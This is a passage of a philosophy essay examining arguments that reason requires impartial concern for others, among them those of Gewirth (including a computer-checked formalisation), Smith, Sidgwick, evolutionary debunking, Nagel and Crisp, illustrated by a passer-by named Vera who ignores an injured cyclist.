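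Even people who value impartiality may object to Hare's utilitarian conclusion. Mackie (1984), in *Rights, utility, and universalization*, argued that adding up preferences fails to respect the separateness of persons, and proposed a theory based on individual rights to things like life, health and liberty. In his reply, *Rights, utility, and universalization* (1984), Hare found it "rather mysterious" that people who insist on a right to equal concern should object when utilitarians give equal weight to equal interests. Mackie and Hare disagree about what equal concern involves, but Vera hasn't agreed to show equal concern.

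Vera also has a simpler way out, which is to make no moral judgements. She can want an ambulance and offer to pay for it without saying that anyone ought to call one. Hare admitted that such an amoralist does not contradict herself. He argued that she would be unwise, because people with moral habits generally do better in life, and that someone raising a child only for the child's sake would teach it morality for this reason. He may well be right, but his argument concerns Vera's interests and does not identify a mistake in her reasoning. Mackie likewise distinguished the claim that moral judgements are universalizable, which may be a truth about moral language, from the claim that people should act only on principles they can universalize, which is a substantive practical claim that needs an argument.

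### Gewirth's argument from agency

Alan Gewirth tried to close this way out. Vera can give up moral language, but she can't easily give up acting for purposes, and in *Reason and Morality* (1978) he argued that every agent must accept a moral principle on pain of contradicting the fact that she is an agent. He called it the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires her to respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being as well as her own. The argument takes Vera's own point of view throughout, and runs roughly like this:

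1. I act for a purpose that I think good. ("Good" means only that she values it enough to pursue it. Getting home will do.)
2. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
3. So I must have freedom and well-being.
4. So I have a right to them, and other people ought not to take them away.
5. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
6. So every agent has the same right.

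Vera can accept the opening lines without much worry, since they cover only what she needs to act. The last step is an ordinary use of universalizability. If being an agent is enough to give her a right, it also gives the cyclist one.

Most of the controversy is about the move from needing something to having a right to it. A burglar needs the guard to fall asleep, but that need doesn't give the guard a duty to do so. Alasdair MacIntyre objected in *After Virtue* that rights make sense only where people have set up rules that create them. He compared claiming a right without such rules to presenting a cheque in a society that had no money.

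Gewirth answered that Vera would contradict herself by refusing to claim the right. If she denies that other people ought to leave her freedom and well-being alone, she has to accept that they may take both away. Then she accepts that she may be left without them, although she has just said that she *must* have them.

The contradiction disappears once we distinguish what "must" and "may" mean here. A chess player must keep her queen to win, but she knows that her opponent may take it. She is using "must" for what her purpose requires and "may" for what the rules allow him to do. Vera could similarly say that she must have her freedom, that nobody has a duty to leave her with it, and that she will fight anyone who tries to take it.

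Gewirth's defenders reply that the right in line 4 is a claim Vera makes by her own standards, whether or not anyone else has a reason to respect it, and is not yet a moral right. That makes line 4 easier to accept, but it weakens what follows. Universalizing such a claim shows only that, by each agent's own standards, other people ought not to interfere with *that* agent. Vera can agree that the cyclist must make such a claim by his standards, just as the egoist agreed that he should pursue his own good, and still deny that it binds her. Korsgaard thinks that people share reasons in a way that would make the cyclist's claim bind Vera, but Gewirth needs an argument for that.

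Gewirth's argument therefore needs a sense of "right" that is weak enough for Vera's needs to support her claim to one, but strong enough to bind her once the cyclist has one too. He doesn't seem to have found such a sense. Deryck Beyleveld, who wrote a book defending the argument, acknowledges in *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights* (2012) that it has met with widespread scepticism.

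### What a computer-checked version settles

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, translated the argument into Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. One of their interests was András Kornai's proposal to build the principle into artificial general intelligence. Kornai hoped that a machine that recognised itself and humans as agents would then have to respect human rights or contradict itself.

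Isabelle accepted the proof, but Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add premises that Gewirth hadn't stated. In plain English, the central part of their proof goes like this:

1. Vera needs freedom and well-being for any purpose, so they are good for her, more or less by definition.
2. *Added:* if something is possible, and is good for an agent by definition, then it ought to come about.
3. So it ought to be the case that Vera has freedom and well-being.
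4. *Added:* if something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible.
5. *Added:* something is possible exactly when nobody interferes with it.
6. So it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with Vera's freedom and well-being, which is what having a right to them means.

The proof assumes nothing special about Vera, so the same goes for every agent.

They also used a program that searches for small models, and it found one with a single individual and two possible worlds in which all the premises are true. So the premises of this argument, which people have disputed for decades, don't contradict one another. The proof shows that the conclusion follows from them. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, report that a standard laptop can check the whole proof in under a second.

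No program can establish whether the premises are true, and the second line is the disputed step in another form. It moves from what is good *for Vera* to what *ought to be*, without specifying by whose standards. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call the obligation "instrumental", but their logic cannot specify whose purposes an "ought" serves. An egoist would accept that Vera ought, for her own purposes, to protect her freedom, but would reject the premise as written. They chose this premise because it was the weakest they could find that made the proof work, which suggests how much Gewirth's original argument left out.

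The same premise affects the claim that logic alone extends the right from one agent to everyone. In the 2018 theorem, each agent has the right *from that agent's own perspective*, which seems like something the egoist could accept. In April 2019, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added a stronger version, and the proof in their paper of that year concludes that every agent has the right from every perspective. They point out that the generalization from "I" to everyone uses no moral principle. That is true of the final step, but the premise about what ought to come about already covered whatever is good by definition for *any* agent. Vera would have to accept that the cyclist's freedom and well-being ought to come about before she could use the proof to show that he has a right to them. This is not an objection to Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's project, since they say they were demonstrating a method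 and not defending Gewirth.

A right against interference may not help the cyclist much either, since Vera didn't break his leg. Gewirth thought agents must also rescue one another when they can do so without a comparable loss to themselves, and by his principle, Vera would then have acted wrongly. But the principle would still protect only what people need in order to act, and she could otherwise favour herself as much as she liked.

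### Smith's argument from the capacity to know

Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, starts from what makes someone a *good* agent, whereas Gewirth started from what an agent needs. Constitutivists try to derive reasons for action from what being an agent involves. Smith thinks the concept of an agent includes a standard for being a good one, as the concept of a toaster does and that of a pebble doesn't. Just as a good toaster browns bread without burning it, a good agent knows the world she lives in and gets what she wants in it.

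Hume could agree so far, but Smith thinks that these two abilities can conflict. Suppose Vera wants to believe that the cyclist is only resting. An agent perfect at getting what she wants would believe this whether or not it was true, while an agent perfect at knowing the world would believe it only if it was true. No agent can be perfect in both ways, so Hume's picture of an ideal agent contradicts itself.

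Smith repairs the picture by giving the ideal agent an extra desire, and then argues that this desire has to spread:

1. She wants not to interfere with her own knowing *now*, and this desire overrides any wish to believe something regardless of the truth.
2. She also wants not to interfere with her knowing *later*. Someone who arranges to deceive herself tomorrow is no better an agent than someone who deceives herself today.
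3. The same applies to getting what she wants. An ideal agent doesn't lay traps to frustrate her future self, and does what she can to make sure that she will still have both abilities.
4. It would be ad hoc to stop at herself. She has direct control only over her present beliefs and desires. She can affect her own later ones only from outside, as she can affect other people's.
5. So she wants to help everyone who depends on her to have these abilities, and not to interfere with anyone's use of them.

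Smith adds that what is good relative to a person is whatever an ideal version of her would want for its own sake. It follows that Vera has a reason to help the cyclist, even though she doesn't want to. He thinks much of ordinary morality follows as well. A man who promises to meet a friend at the cinema and doesn't bother to turn up has given her a false belief and spoiled her plans for the evening, so he has interfered with both of her abilities.

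A follower of Hume could say that having knowledge and satisfying desires are two separate abilities, and that improving one sometimes weakens the other. Smith considers this the best Humean reply, but thinks we should prefer a more unified picture if there is one. Clippy, which wants only paperclips, seems unified enough, since it has no desire to believe anything false for its own sake. Smith would answer that an ideal agent must keep its abilities across a wide range of possible circumstances, including those in which it has quite different desires.

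### Bukoski's objections and two replies

Bukoski (2016) doubted most of these steps in *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism*. Lindeman presents Bukoski's arguments in detail in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, a partial defence of Smith.

One of his objections is that a good agent need not look after her future abilities, since many things are good of their kind without lasting, such as a missile that destroys itself. Lindeman replies that even a missile's guidance system has to last until it has done its job, and that an agent's job is never done. Telling a joke ends with the punch line, but spending time with friends has no such end, and neither do most of the things people want for their own sake, like being a good neighbour. This seems a fair answer for people with projects of that sort, but it is less convincing for someone who wants only one thing for its own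 sake, such as to finish a cathedral, and doesn't mind what happens to her afterwards.

Bukoski also suspects that Smith uses "ideal" in two senses. An agent can be ideal by the standards of her kind, as a toaster can, or she can be ideally placed to judge what is worth wanting. Smith's account of reasons originally relied on the second sense, so it is unclear why Vera should care what an agent who is ideal in the first sense would want. Lindeman replies that an agent without the desire to protect her own thinking would arrive at true beliefs about what is worth wanting only by luck, and someone ideally placed to judge shouldn't need luck. This reply works best for a desire to protect one's *own* thinking.

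His most serious objection, for our purposes, is to Smith's step from Vera herself to other people. The cyclist, unlike Vera's future self, is a different person from Vera. Unless Smith can explain why this difference doesn't matter, he seems to be assuming the impartiality he set out to prove.

Lindeman thinks Smith has a better argument, which doesn't require him to dismiss the difference. Agents depend on one another, so if Vera leaves the cyclist to suffer, she may be harming someone whose help she will one day need, which would indirectly damage her own future abilities. That is very unlikely with most strangers, but an ideal agent must be ready for every possibility, and she might come to depend on anyone.

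But the same reasoning can point the other way, since the cyclist might also recover and run her over, and a perfectly cautious agent would have to be ready for that too. If she helps people only because she may need them, the natural policy is to help those likely to be useful. Lindeman, who is not convinced that Smith's project ultimately succeeds, grants that his conclusion may look stronger than the argument warrants, but answers that the standard for an ideal agent is that demanding.

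Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, puts more weight on the requirement that an ideal agent act well *robustly*, rather than by luck. On a Humean view, an agent surrounded by others can be sure of doing what she has most reason to do only if their desires happen to fit with hers, she is powerful enough to dominate them, or they can't reach her. If all ideal agents want to help and not to interfere, each can be much surer of doing so. Smith concludes that agents who lack these desires are open to criticism.

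This explains very well why Vera should want *other people* to have such desires, but it doesn't show that she should have them herself. Even a burglar is safest in a town where everyone else is honest. Smith can reply that a standard for agents must apply to every agent, including Vera. But then he is judging her partly by how well a community of agents would get on, and someone who only wants to know whether *she* is a good agent could ask why that should count.

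Smith also accepts the complaint that his conclusion is vague. It leaves people with reasons to help others, not to interfere with them, and otherwise to do whatever they want, but it barely specifies how much each reason should weigh. He suggests that people could settle the weights by agreeing on social rules or doing more philosophy. That is a sensible answer, but it means that his argument doesn't establish impartiality. Vera's *w* for the cyclist could be well below 1, and she could meet Smith's standard by phoning for the ambulance and then favouring herself for the rest of the week.

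### Why be an agent?

David Enoch has a more general objection to arguments of this kind. In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), he imagined a "shmagent", a being very much like an agent but without whatever aims or desires the constitutivist says that agents must have. If someone tells Vera that she can't be a real agent unless she wants to help people, she can say that she is content to be a shmagent. She would be like someone who moves chess pieces around because she enjoys the patterns. We can tell her that this isn't really chess, but she may have no reason to play chess. (Enoch later examined Smith's version directly in *Constitutivism on rabbits hats and holy grails*.)

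The usual answer to "Why should I be an agent?" is that only an agent can ask it. When Vera asks, she wants an answer and thinks that asking is a way to get one, so she is already acting on a desire and a belief. She can decide to quit a game of chess, but deciding to quit being an agent would itself be an exercise of agency.

Enoch doesn't think this is enough. A prisoner whose guards force her to play chess all day can't leave the game either, and she can still wonder whether she has any reason to win. *Rationality, Shmationality* extends his objection to the requirement that a person's attitudes fit together. If the extended objection works, someone could even ask why her attitudes should fit together.

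*Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* offers a different defence. The constitutivist wouldn't need to give a non-agent a reason to become an agent, even if it could sensibly ask for one. People owe tax because of where they live, whether or not they had a good reason to live there. If being an agent gives someone reasons in the same way, she has them whether or not she had a reason to be an agent.

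This is a good reply to the demand for a reason to be an agent, but it assumes that being an agent brings with it reasons to help. Vera's asking a question also doesn't show that she has to live up to Smith's ideal, just as a toaster's getting hot doesn't show that it is a good toaster. To ask, she needs only some beliefs and a wish for an answer, and she can have both without caring what happens to the cyclist.

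## Sidgwick's principle of benevolence and the evolutionary case against egoism

Gewirth and Smith tried to derive concern for other people from what it takes to be an agent. Henry Sidgwick (1907) used no such derivation in *The Methods of Ethics*. He thought that anyone who reflected carefully on the claim that one person's good matters no more than another's would see that it was true, just as they would see that adding equals to equals gives equals.

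### From parts and wholes to benevolence

Sidgwick had strict standards for self-evidence. He allowed that "I ought to keep my promises" might be true, but he thought it needed a justification. He dismissed other supposed axioms as empty, such as the claim that justice means giving every man his own, because "his own" usually means only what it is right for him to have. A real axiom had to have clear terms, still seem self-evident after careful thought, and be consistent with other accepted claims, and experts had to agree on it.

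Sidgwick accepted a version of universalizability, but he admitted that it gives little guidance. It only puts the burden of proof on someone who treats another person in a way she would complain about if it were done to her.

He reached benevolence by thinking about parts and wholes. A life has better and worse stretches, and we can add them up to get a person's good on the whole. Sidgwick thought that the date of an experience is no reason in itself to count it for more or less, so an hour of toothache next month is as bad as an hour of the same toothache today. We can add up the goods of different people in the same way, and he called the total universal good. His argument then runs:

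1. One individual's good is no more important than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless more good is likely to come about in one case than in the other.
2. A rational being ought to aim at good generally, so far as she can bring it about, and not only at one part of it.
3. So each person ought to care about anyone else's good as much as her own, except where it is smaller, or where she is less able to know what it is or to bring it about.

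The conclusion is full impartiality, with a *w* of 1 for everybody, but the exceptions matter a good deal in practice. Sidgwick thought that people usually know their own needs best and work hardest for themselves, so there would be less happiness overall if everyone spent as much effort on strangers as on themselves. This doesn't excuse Vera, because she knows exactly what the cyclist needs and is the only person there to provide it.

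The second line matters more to the argument than the first, because Vera could agree that the universe, if it had a point of view, would favour nobody, and still reply that she isn't the universe. Sidgwick reported the second line as separately evident to him rather than inferring it from the first, so he had little more to offer an opponent who didn't find it evident.

### The egoist's escape

Sidgwick also explained how an egoist could avoid his argument by stating her view in a certain way, and he did so more clearly than most egoists have.

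If an egoist says that her happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, perhaps because nature designed her to seek it, Sidgwick can reply that it is only one part of universal good, and no more important than anyone else's equal happiness. But if she says only that she ought to take her own happiness as her ultimate end, she makes no claim about what is good from that point of view, and Sidgwick saw "no opening for any line of reasoning" that would lead her to care about happiness in general.

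Sidgwick took this point seriously. He thought common sense treats the distinction between one individual and another as "real and fundamental". Vera is concerned with how her own life goes in a way that she isn't with the cyclist's, and Sidgwick didn't see how anyone could prove that this difference shouldn't determine her ultimate end. Other people could still appeal to her sympathies, or show her that people usually benefit from being kind. But if she helped for that benefit, she would be treating other people's happiness as a means to her own.

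G. E. Moore, who had attended Sidgwick's lectures, tried to rule out this defence of egoism in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He asked what an egoist could mean by "my own good". A holiday can be mine, and so can my enjoyment of it, but Moore thought that the *goodness* of my enjoying it couldn't belong to me or to anyone else. On his view, if it is good that I have the holiday, it is good absolutely, and everyone has as much reason as I do to see that I get it. Moore concluded that an egoist who says each person should pursue only his own happiness must think that each person's happiness is the only good thing there is, which is a contradiction if there is more than one person.

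Few philosophers now accept this argument. Most people understand what it means for something to be good *for* someone without being good absolutely. A rival's broken ankle may be good for a sprinter, who can know this without thinking that the world is better for it. And even if Moore were right about "good", an egoist could drop the word and go back to saying that each person has most reason to seek their own happiness. To find a contradiction in that, Moore has to assume that reasons come only from what is good absolutely, which is exactly what the egoist denies. (Nagel later argued on other grounds that a reason for one person must be a reason for everyone.)

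### Why Sidgwick was left with two principles

Sidgwick took the egoist seriously partly because he too found her principle convincing. He said he was no more certain that it is reasonable to aim at general happiness than that it is reasonable to aim at one's own. He thought a person might find benevolence self-evident and still hold that it would be irrational to sacrifice her own happiness to any other end. He called this the "Dualism of the Practical Reason" and said he had learned it from the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler.

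The two principles would never conflict in practice if doing good were always in a person's own interest, so Sidgwick examined closely whether it is. He thought that selfish people tend to get bored, and that most people would be happier if they developed more sympathy. But duty can require someone to risk her life for people she hardly knows. Sympathy can even make the conflict worse, because people feel it most strongly for family and friends, whose happiness they may have to sacrifice for the general good. God could make duty and self-interest agree through rewards and punishments. However, Sidgwick had no intuition that such a God exists, and he didn't think that wanting virtue to be rewarded was much evidence that it is.

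So two claims that each seemed self-evident conflicted, and this failed his third test. Sidgwick did not conclude that people should abandon morality. When duty and self-interest agree, reason still supports doing one's duty. When they conflict, he thought reason would not move us either way, and the stronger of our non-rational impulses would decide. He left open one way to reconcile duty and self-interest. If scientists may accept some assumptions only because their beliefs wouldn't be coherent without them, perhaps we may assume for the same reason that doing our duty is in our self-interest in the end.

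Sidgwick's despair may have been premature. Derek Parfit and Roger Crisp have both pointed out that each principle could supply reasons that have some weight without always being decisive (reported in Singer and de Lazari-Radek 2016, *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*). Vera's lost minute would then give her a weak reason to walk on, and the cyclist's agony would give her a strong reason to phone. This would remove Sidgwick's conflict, but the resulting concern would be partial rather than impartial. Parfit imagines that after a shipwreck you can save either yourself or a stranger who would live somewhat longer. He thinks you have sufficient reason to save yourself, because the outcome would be only slightly worse and you have a great deal to lose.

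Singer and de Lazari-Radek reject this description of the choice because they hold that *all* reasons for action are impartial. Considered impartially, the stranger's years count as much as yours, and there are more of them. To defend this view, Singer and de Lazari-Radek need grounds for distrusting the common intuition that a person's own life gives her special reasons, and they look for those grounds in evolution.

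### Street's evolutionary challenge

Their argument began as a reply to Sharon Street, the philosopher who defended the coherent Caligula. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argued that evolution has had an enormous influence on what people value. Realists therefore have to explain how this influence relates to the truths about value that they believe in, and she thinks that both of the possible answers are bad:

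- Perhaps there is no relation. Then it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led us to the right values. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.
- Perhaps evolution favoured people who could grasp the truth about value. But this is a scientific claim, and it has a simpler rival. Parents who cared about their children left more descendants, whether or not children's lives are valuable independently of what anyone wants.

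Street argues that realism would leave us knowing nothing about value, and concludes that realism is false. If what is valuable depends on what we care about, it is no coincidence that the two match.

Her challenge includes a debunking argument, which attacks the justification for a belief by showing that its cause had nothing to do with its truth. Sidgwick thought his axioms were safe from such attacks because nobody had shown that their causes tended to make them *false*. That standard is too lenient, because a man who picks his beliefs about train times by tossing a coin isn't justified in holding them, even though the coin toss doesn't tend to make them false.

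### De Lazari-Radek and Singer's reply

The philosophers de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, accepted much of Street's argument but thought that benevolence survives it. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. We shouldn't trust a moral intuition if evolution would have given it to us whether or not it was true.
2. Evolution would have led us to favour ourselves and our families in any case.
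3. It would not have led us to care equally about strangers, because people who made sacrifices for strangers would usually have left fewer descendants.
4. So belief in universal benevolence must have some other source, most likely reason.
5. So we can trust benevolence but not egoism, and Sidgwick's conflict is resolved.

Why would evolution have given us the ability to see a truth that does nothing for our survival? *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*, a 2015 blog post critical of their paper, reports their answer that reason comes as a package. Our ancestors needed to reason to solve practical problems, and the same ability lets some of us do advanced physics, which was no use to them. It may also let us grasp moral truths.

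The post objects that this shows only how we *could* have come to see such truths. If belief in benevolence is a by-product of a useful ability, we have already explained the belief without assuming that it is true. After all, people also reason their way to false theories that are of no use to their genes. *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology* (Andes 2019) argues that benevolence is open to debunking too, and that either both of Sidgwick's principles are debunked or neither is. *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* (Cofnas 2020) devotes a chapter to how people might have come to believe in universal benevolence for reasons unrelated to its truth.

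The post also points out that debunking a belief doesn't change what a person cares about. Vera can keep putting herself first without believing it is objectively true that she should.

### Evolution favours partial concern

Another difficulty is that evolution is unlikely to produce egoists. When someone asked the biologist J. B. S. Haldane whether he would lay down his life to save his brother, he said no, but he would do it for two brothers or eight cousins. Full siblings share on average half their genes, and first cousins an eighth, so Haldane would only break even by saving exactly two brothers, as Singer and de Lazari-Radek note. If he cared only about spreading his genes, his *w* would be 1/2 for a brother, 1/8 for a cousin, and about 0 for a stranger who would never return the favour. Vera, who might give her brother a kidney but leaves a stranger in the road, fits this pattern quite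 well.

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, argues that this makes egoism the wrong target. Evolution probably does explain why people think they have reason to look after themselves, but believers in universal benevolence think so too. Egoists differ in claiming that people have reason to promote *only* their own good. Our ancestors lived in small, close-knit groups, where caring about nobody else would probably have been a poor strategy, so if anything, evolution may explain why most people reject egoism.

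Singer and de Lazari-Radek conceded in 2016 that evolution would not select for egoism. They replied that egoism is still closer than benevolence to what evolution favours, since looking after oneself usually helps spread one's genes and helping strangers usually doesn't. This is true, but it doesn't explain the "only". Their argument works better against partial concern, which evolution would lead us to expect and which far more people endorse.

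Even there, it's hard to say what evolution can explain. Brad Hooker suggested that it can't account for the intuition that we should give a large benefit to an old, infertile relative before a small one to a young, fertile relative. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answered that universal benevolence already implies this, because the first benefit is larger. They also considered the intuition that we should help the old relative before a stranger who would gain even more, and suggested that people may have learned it from parents and elders who stood to gain from it. Perhaps they did, but if explanations are this easy to find, someone can probably find one for benevolence too.

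Crisp raised a different worry, which is that arithmetic was also useful to our ancestors, yet nobody doubts for that reason that 7 + 5 = 12. Singer and de Lazari-Radek have a good answer. Arithmetic helped people only because they got the sums right, whereas favouring their own children would have been just as useful even if strangers mattered equally. Still, they describe their case for benevolence over egoism as "persuasive but not decisive".

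### Kahane's dilemma

In his main objection, Kahane grants everything de Lazari-Radek and Singer say about evolution. The principle of benevolence is about how much weight to give each person's good, and it leaves open what that good is. De Lazari-Radek and Singer admit that the principle is empty without an account of that good. The obvious starting point is that pain is bad. But if evolution explains any belief about value, it explains that one. Kahane quotes Street, who asks us to imagine how many descendants a creature would have left if it had enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking.

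If de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument undermines partiality, it also undermines the belief that pain is bad. We would then know that everyone's good matters equally, but have little idea what anyone's good is. If they can defend the belief about pain, defenders of partiality can defend their own belief in the same way.

A few views about the good life might survive the first outcome because they are so useless for passing on our genes. Kahane's examples include the ascetic contemplation of philosophical truths and celibate communion with God. Someone who promoted only these goods could be perfectly impartial and still see nothing bad in the cyclist's agony.

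De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggested that if evolution undermines every theory of well-being, it favors none of them, and each keeps whatever other support it had before. Kahane replies by comparing this to members of a cult who disagree about what makes their leader great, and then discover that they admire him only because someone brainwashed them. They shouldn't just go back to arguing about what makes him great.

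Other replies face the second half of the dilemma. One could say that careful reflection independently confirms that pain is bad, but many people say the same of partiality, and Sidgwick said it of egoism. Some realists assume that pain is bad and then explain how evolution could have led us to the truth about it, but partialists can start from their own firm convictions too. Giving up realism, as Street does, would protect the belief about pain from the evolutionary argument, but it would also protect partiality.

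The best reply seems to be that we know pain is bad because we feel it. This could separate the two beliefs, since nobody can feel that her pain matters *more* than a stranger's. Kahane answers that feeling a pain is different from perceiving that it is bad, and that evolution could still explain why we judge it bad. Even if he is wrong, Vera would learn by breaking her leg only that the pain is terrible for her, which egoists never denied. Sidgwick needs the pain to be bad from the point of view of the universe.

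### What impartiality owes a paperclip maximizer

An impartial person also has to decide whose good counts and what that good consists of. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates this by asking what such a person would owe a paperclip maximizer.

An altruist who weighs only pleasure and pain will give no weight to the goals of a Clippy without feelings, however hard it works to make paperclips. Sidgwick would have agreed, because he concluded that only desirable consciousness is ultimately good. But weighing pleasure can mean overriding what people want. Carlsmith imagines that Sally wants pleasure for herself, and that Bob also mostly wants pleasure for Sally. The altruist can give them five units each, or give Sally nine and Bob none. If she adds up the pleasure, she will choose the first option, by ten units to nine, although Sally and Bob would both prefer the second.

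If she weighs preferences instead, she has to give Clippy's some weight. Carlsmith feels some pull towards this when he imagines a Clippy that lies awake hoping for more paperclips. His sympathy fades when he imagines an unfeeling factory, even though its preferences might be the same. If there were enough paperclip maximizers in distant star systems, someone who weighed all preferences equally would have to build paperclip factories instead of saving human lives. If there were enough sadists, she would have to arrange for suffering that none of them would ever see. Carlsmith is unwilling to do this, and accepts that his altruism will partly reflect his own idea of what is worth giving people.

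Both altruists give equal weight to equal interests, but they disagree about what an interest is and would act very differently. Clippy could also claim to be impartial, since it doesn't want the paperclips for itself and counts one on the far side of the galaxy as much as one in its own warehouse. So a rule of equal weighting doesn't settle which things should be given weight. This doesn't help Vera much, however, because the cyclist is both in agony and wants an ambulance, so both altruists would phone for one.

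### Crisp's change of mind

Crisp defended something like Sidgwick's two principles in a 2006 book, but he has since moved towards de Lazari-Radek and Singer's side. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, an article published that December under the same title as theirs, reports that he now doubts whether self-interest is rational. He still thinks that egoism can resist their evolutionary argument at least as well as benevolence can. His doubts come mainly from comparing two kinds of choice:

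- Two options are alike except that one produces more happiness overall. Crisp thinks no reasonable person could deny that there is some reason to choose it.
- Two options are alike except that in one he does better and an innocent person does worse, while in the other it is the reverse. Here he is more inclined than he used to be to explain away the thought that he has a special reason to favour himself.

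Crisp also imagines two planets. The rational beings on one will sacrifice value for no reason. Those on the other are entirely unselfish and sacrifice their own good for others, because they give no weight to whose good it is. He finds the first group's rationality more doubtful than the second's.

That seems right, but it shows only that a rational person *can* be unselfish, and Sidgwick's egoist can accept that. To challenge her, we would have to imagine a third planet, where people give their own interests a little extra weight, and find something irrational about them.

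Crisp's other reason for doubt draws on Parfit's work on personal identity. Egoism relies on a self that lasts through time, and Crisp now takes more seriously the Buddhist idea that there are only moments of consciousness. If there is no lasting self, we could still think that more well-being is better than less, but it is harder to make sense of the egoist's idea of her own good.

However, he doesn't think philosophers should be confident about any of this. Philosophers have always disagreed, and he sees no good reason to think he is better placed than the equally able and well-informed people who disagree with him. He argues that the rational response is to suspend judgement. A philosopher's position will still seem true to her, but she should stop believing that it, rather than somebody else's, is true. He suggests that philosophers pause the contest between the main moral theories and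 instead study how morality evolved, how anyone could know moral truths, and why people disagree about them.

Sidgwick's fourth test, that experts agree on an axiom, supports some of this caution, because neither egoism nor benevolence has ever passed it. But philosophers also disagree about how to respond to disagreement, so Crisp's advice seems to require him to suspend judgement about the advice itself.

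Suspending judgement wouldn't clear Vera, either. If she doesn't know whether the cyclist's agony gives her a reason to phone, she can't be confident that it doesn't. Someone who wanted to do whatever she had most reason to do might well give up a minute to phone in case it did, though nothing in Crisp's article requires Vera to want that.

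## Whether the fact that an interest is mine can be a reason

If Crisp has a special reason to favour himself over an innocent person, it can only be that *he* is the one who would benefit. In 1970 Thomas Nagel argued that this is never a reason in its own right. He started from something Vera already believes, that she is one person among many and the others are as real as she is. He didn't appeal to self-evidence, as Sidgwick had, or to evolution.

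Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (Spanish edition, *La posibilidad del altruismo*, 2020) opens with the claim that action, like thought, is subject to rational requirements, and that altruism is one of them. By altruism he meant a requirement, not affection for the human race or any other feeling. He wanted one that nobody could escape by saying she lacked some desire, which is how Vera has escaped several of the arguments so far.

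### Nagel's argument in *The Possibility of Altruism*

People often ask a bully, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" As Korsgaard (1993) explains in *The Reasons We Can Share*, Nagel thought the question works because the bully can see that he would not only dislike it but resent it, and so would think that his tormentor had a reason to stop. But to a stranger he is just somebody, so if his pain would give a stranger a reason to stop, it does so because it is somebody's pain, and other people's pain gives him reasons too.

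Vera could reply that she would feel no resentment, only bad luck. Nagel's main argument doesn't depend on resentment. In his example, a man is about to step on the gouty toes of someone called T. N., who has a reason to move his foot. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. When T. N. thinks "I have a reason to move my foot", he accepts a justification for moving it, and this is enough to explain why he moves it. Nagel called this the judgement's motivational content.
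2. T. N. can also describe the scene impersonally, without saying which of the people in it is him. If he is one person among others equally real, this description leaves out nothing that is happening.
3. So the impersonal judgement "T. N. has a reason to move his foot" should have the same motivational content as the personal one.
4. If the reason is agent-relative, it doesn't. The judgement leaves him unmoved until he adds "and I am T. N."
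5. So someone who accepts only agent-relative reasons can't think about himself impersonally in the way he thinks about himself personally. Nagel called this split dissociation. He considered it a practical form of solipsism, the view that one's own mind is the only real one.

Nagel concluded that an agent-relative reason is acceptable only if it derives from an agent-neutral one. T. N. may save his toes because someone's toes are in danger and he is well placed to save them, but not simply because they are his. (Nagel modelled the argument on a similar one about prudence.)

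Nagel asks for more than universalizability. An egoist can satisfy universalizability by agreeing that T. N. should move his foot, without caring whether he does. Nagel objects that she doesn't really accept the justification when she states it impersonally. If he is right, partial concern faces the same objection, because "she is my daughter" refers back to the speaker just as "it is my foot" does.

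### Sturgeon's objection and Nagel's retreat

Nicholas Sturgeon published a damaging reply to Nagel in 1974. As Thomas explains in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest* (2026), an article in an undergraduate philosophy journal, Sturgeon asked how an impersonal judgement could move anyone. He thought Nagel had to assume that a judgement moves a person only if it is the judgement that she has a reason, or implies this together with her other beliefs.

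Suppose a baseball player believes that the runner on first base has a reason to try to steal second. This belief will move him if he also believes that he is the runner on first base, even if the reason is purely agent-relative. So agent-relative reasons can keep their force when people state them impersonally.

Nagel could answer that the player isn't allowed to use the belief that he is the runner while taking the impersonal standpoint. But then the player can't conclude from that standpoint that *he* has any reason. The judgement that anyone has a reason to stop someone's pain wouldn't move him either, because he couldn't add that it applies to him. Believers in agent-neutral reasons would then be as dissociated as egoists.

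Nagel's best reply is to deny that judgements move people only in this way. He later said that judging something good or bad agent-neutrally already means having a reason to want or not want it, before thinking about who one is. That may be true, but an egoist has no particular reason to accept it.

The philosopher Adrian Piper doubts the last step, from dissociation to solipsism. In *Nagel's Internalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, she imagines believing strongly that someone ought to clean up the garbage in the neighbourhood, but not being moved to do it until she adds that this someone is her. She may think of others as "someone" and of herself as "me", and still have a vivid sense of their reality and great sympathy for them. Vera has less sympathy, but she doesn't doubt that the cyclist's agony is real.

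In a postscript dated March 1978, Nagel wrote that he now thought his argument showed only that every agent-relative reason has a corresponding agent-neutral one. The agent-relative reason might still have some force of its own, because people can avoid a radical split between the personal and impersonal standpoints without always giving the impersonal one priority.

The revised argument would still rule out egoism, but it would no longer rule out partial concern. Suppose a headache gives everyone a reason of strength 1 to want it gone, and gives the person who has it an extra reason of strength 3. She will then weigh her own headache at 4 and someone else's equally bad headache at 1, so her *w* is a quarter.

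### What Nagel kept

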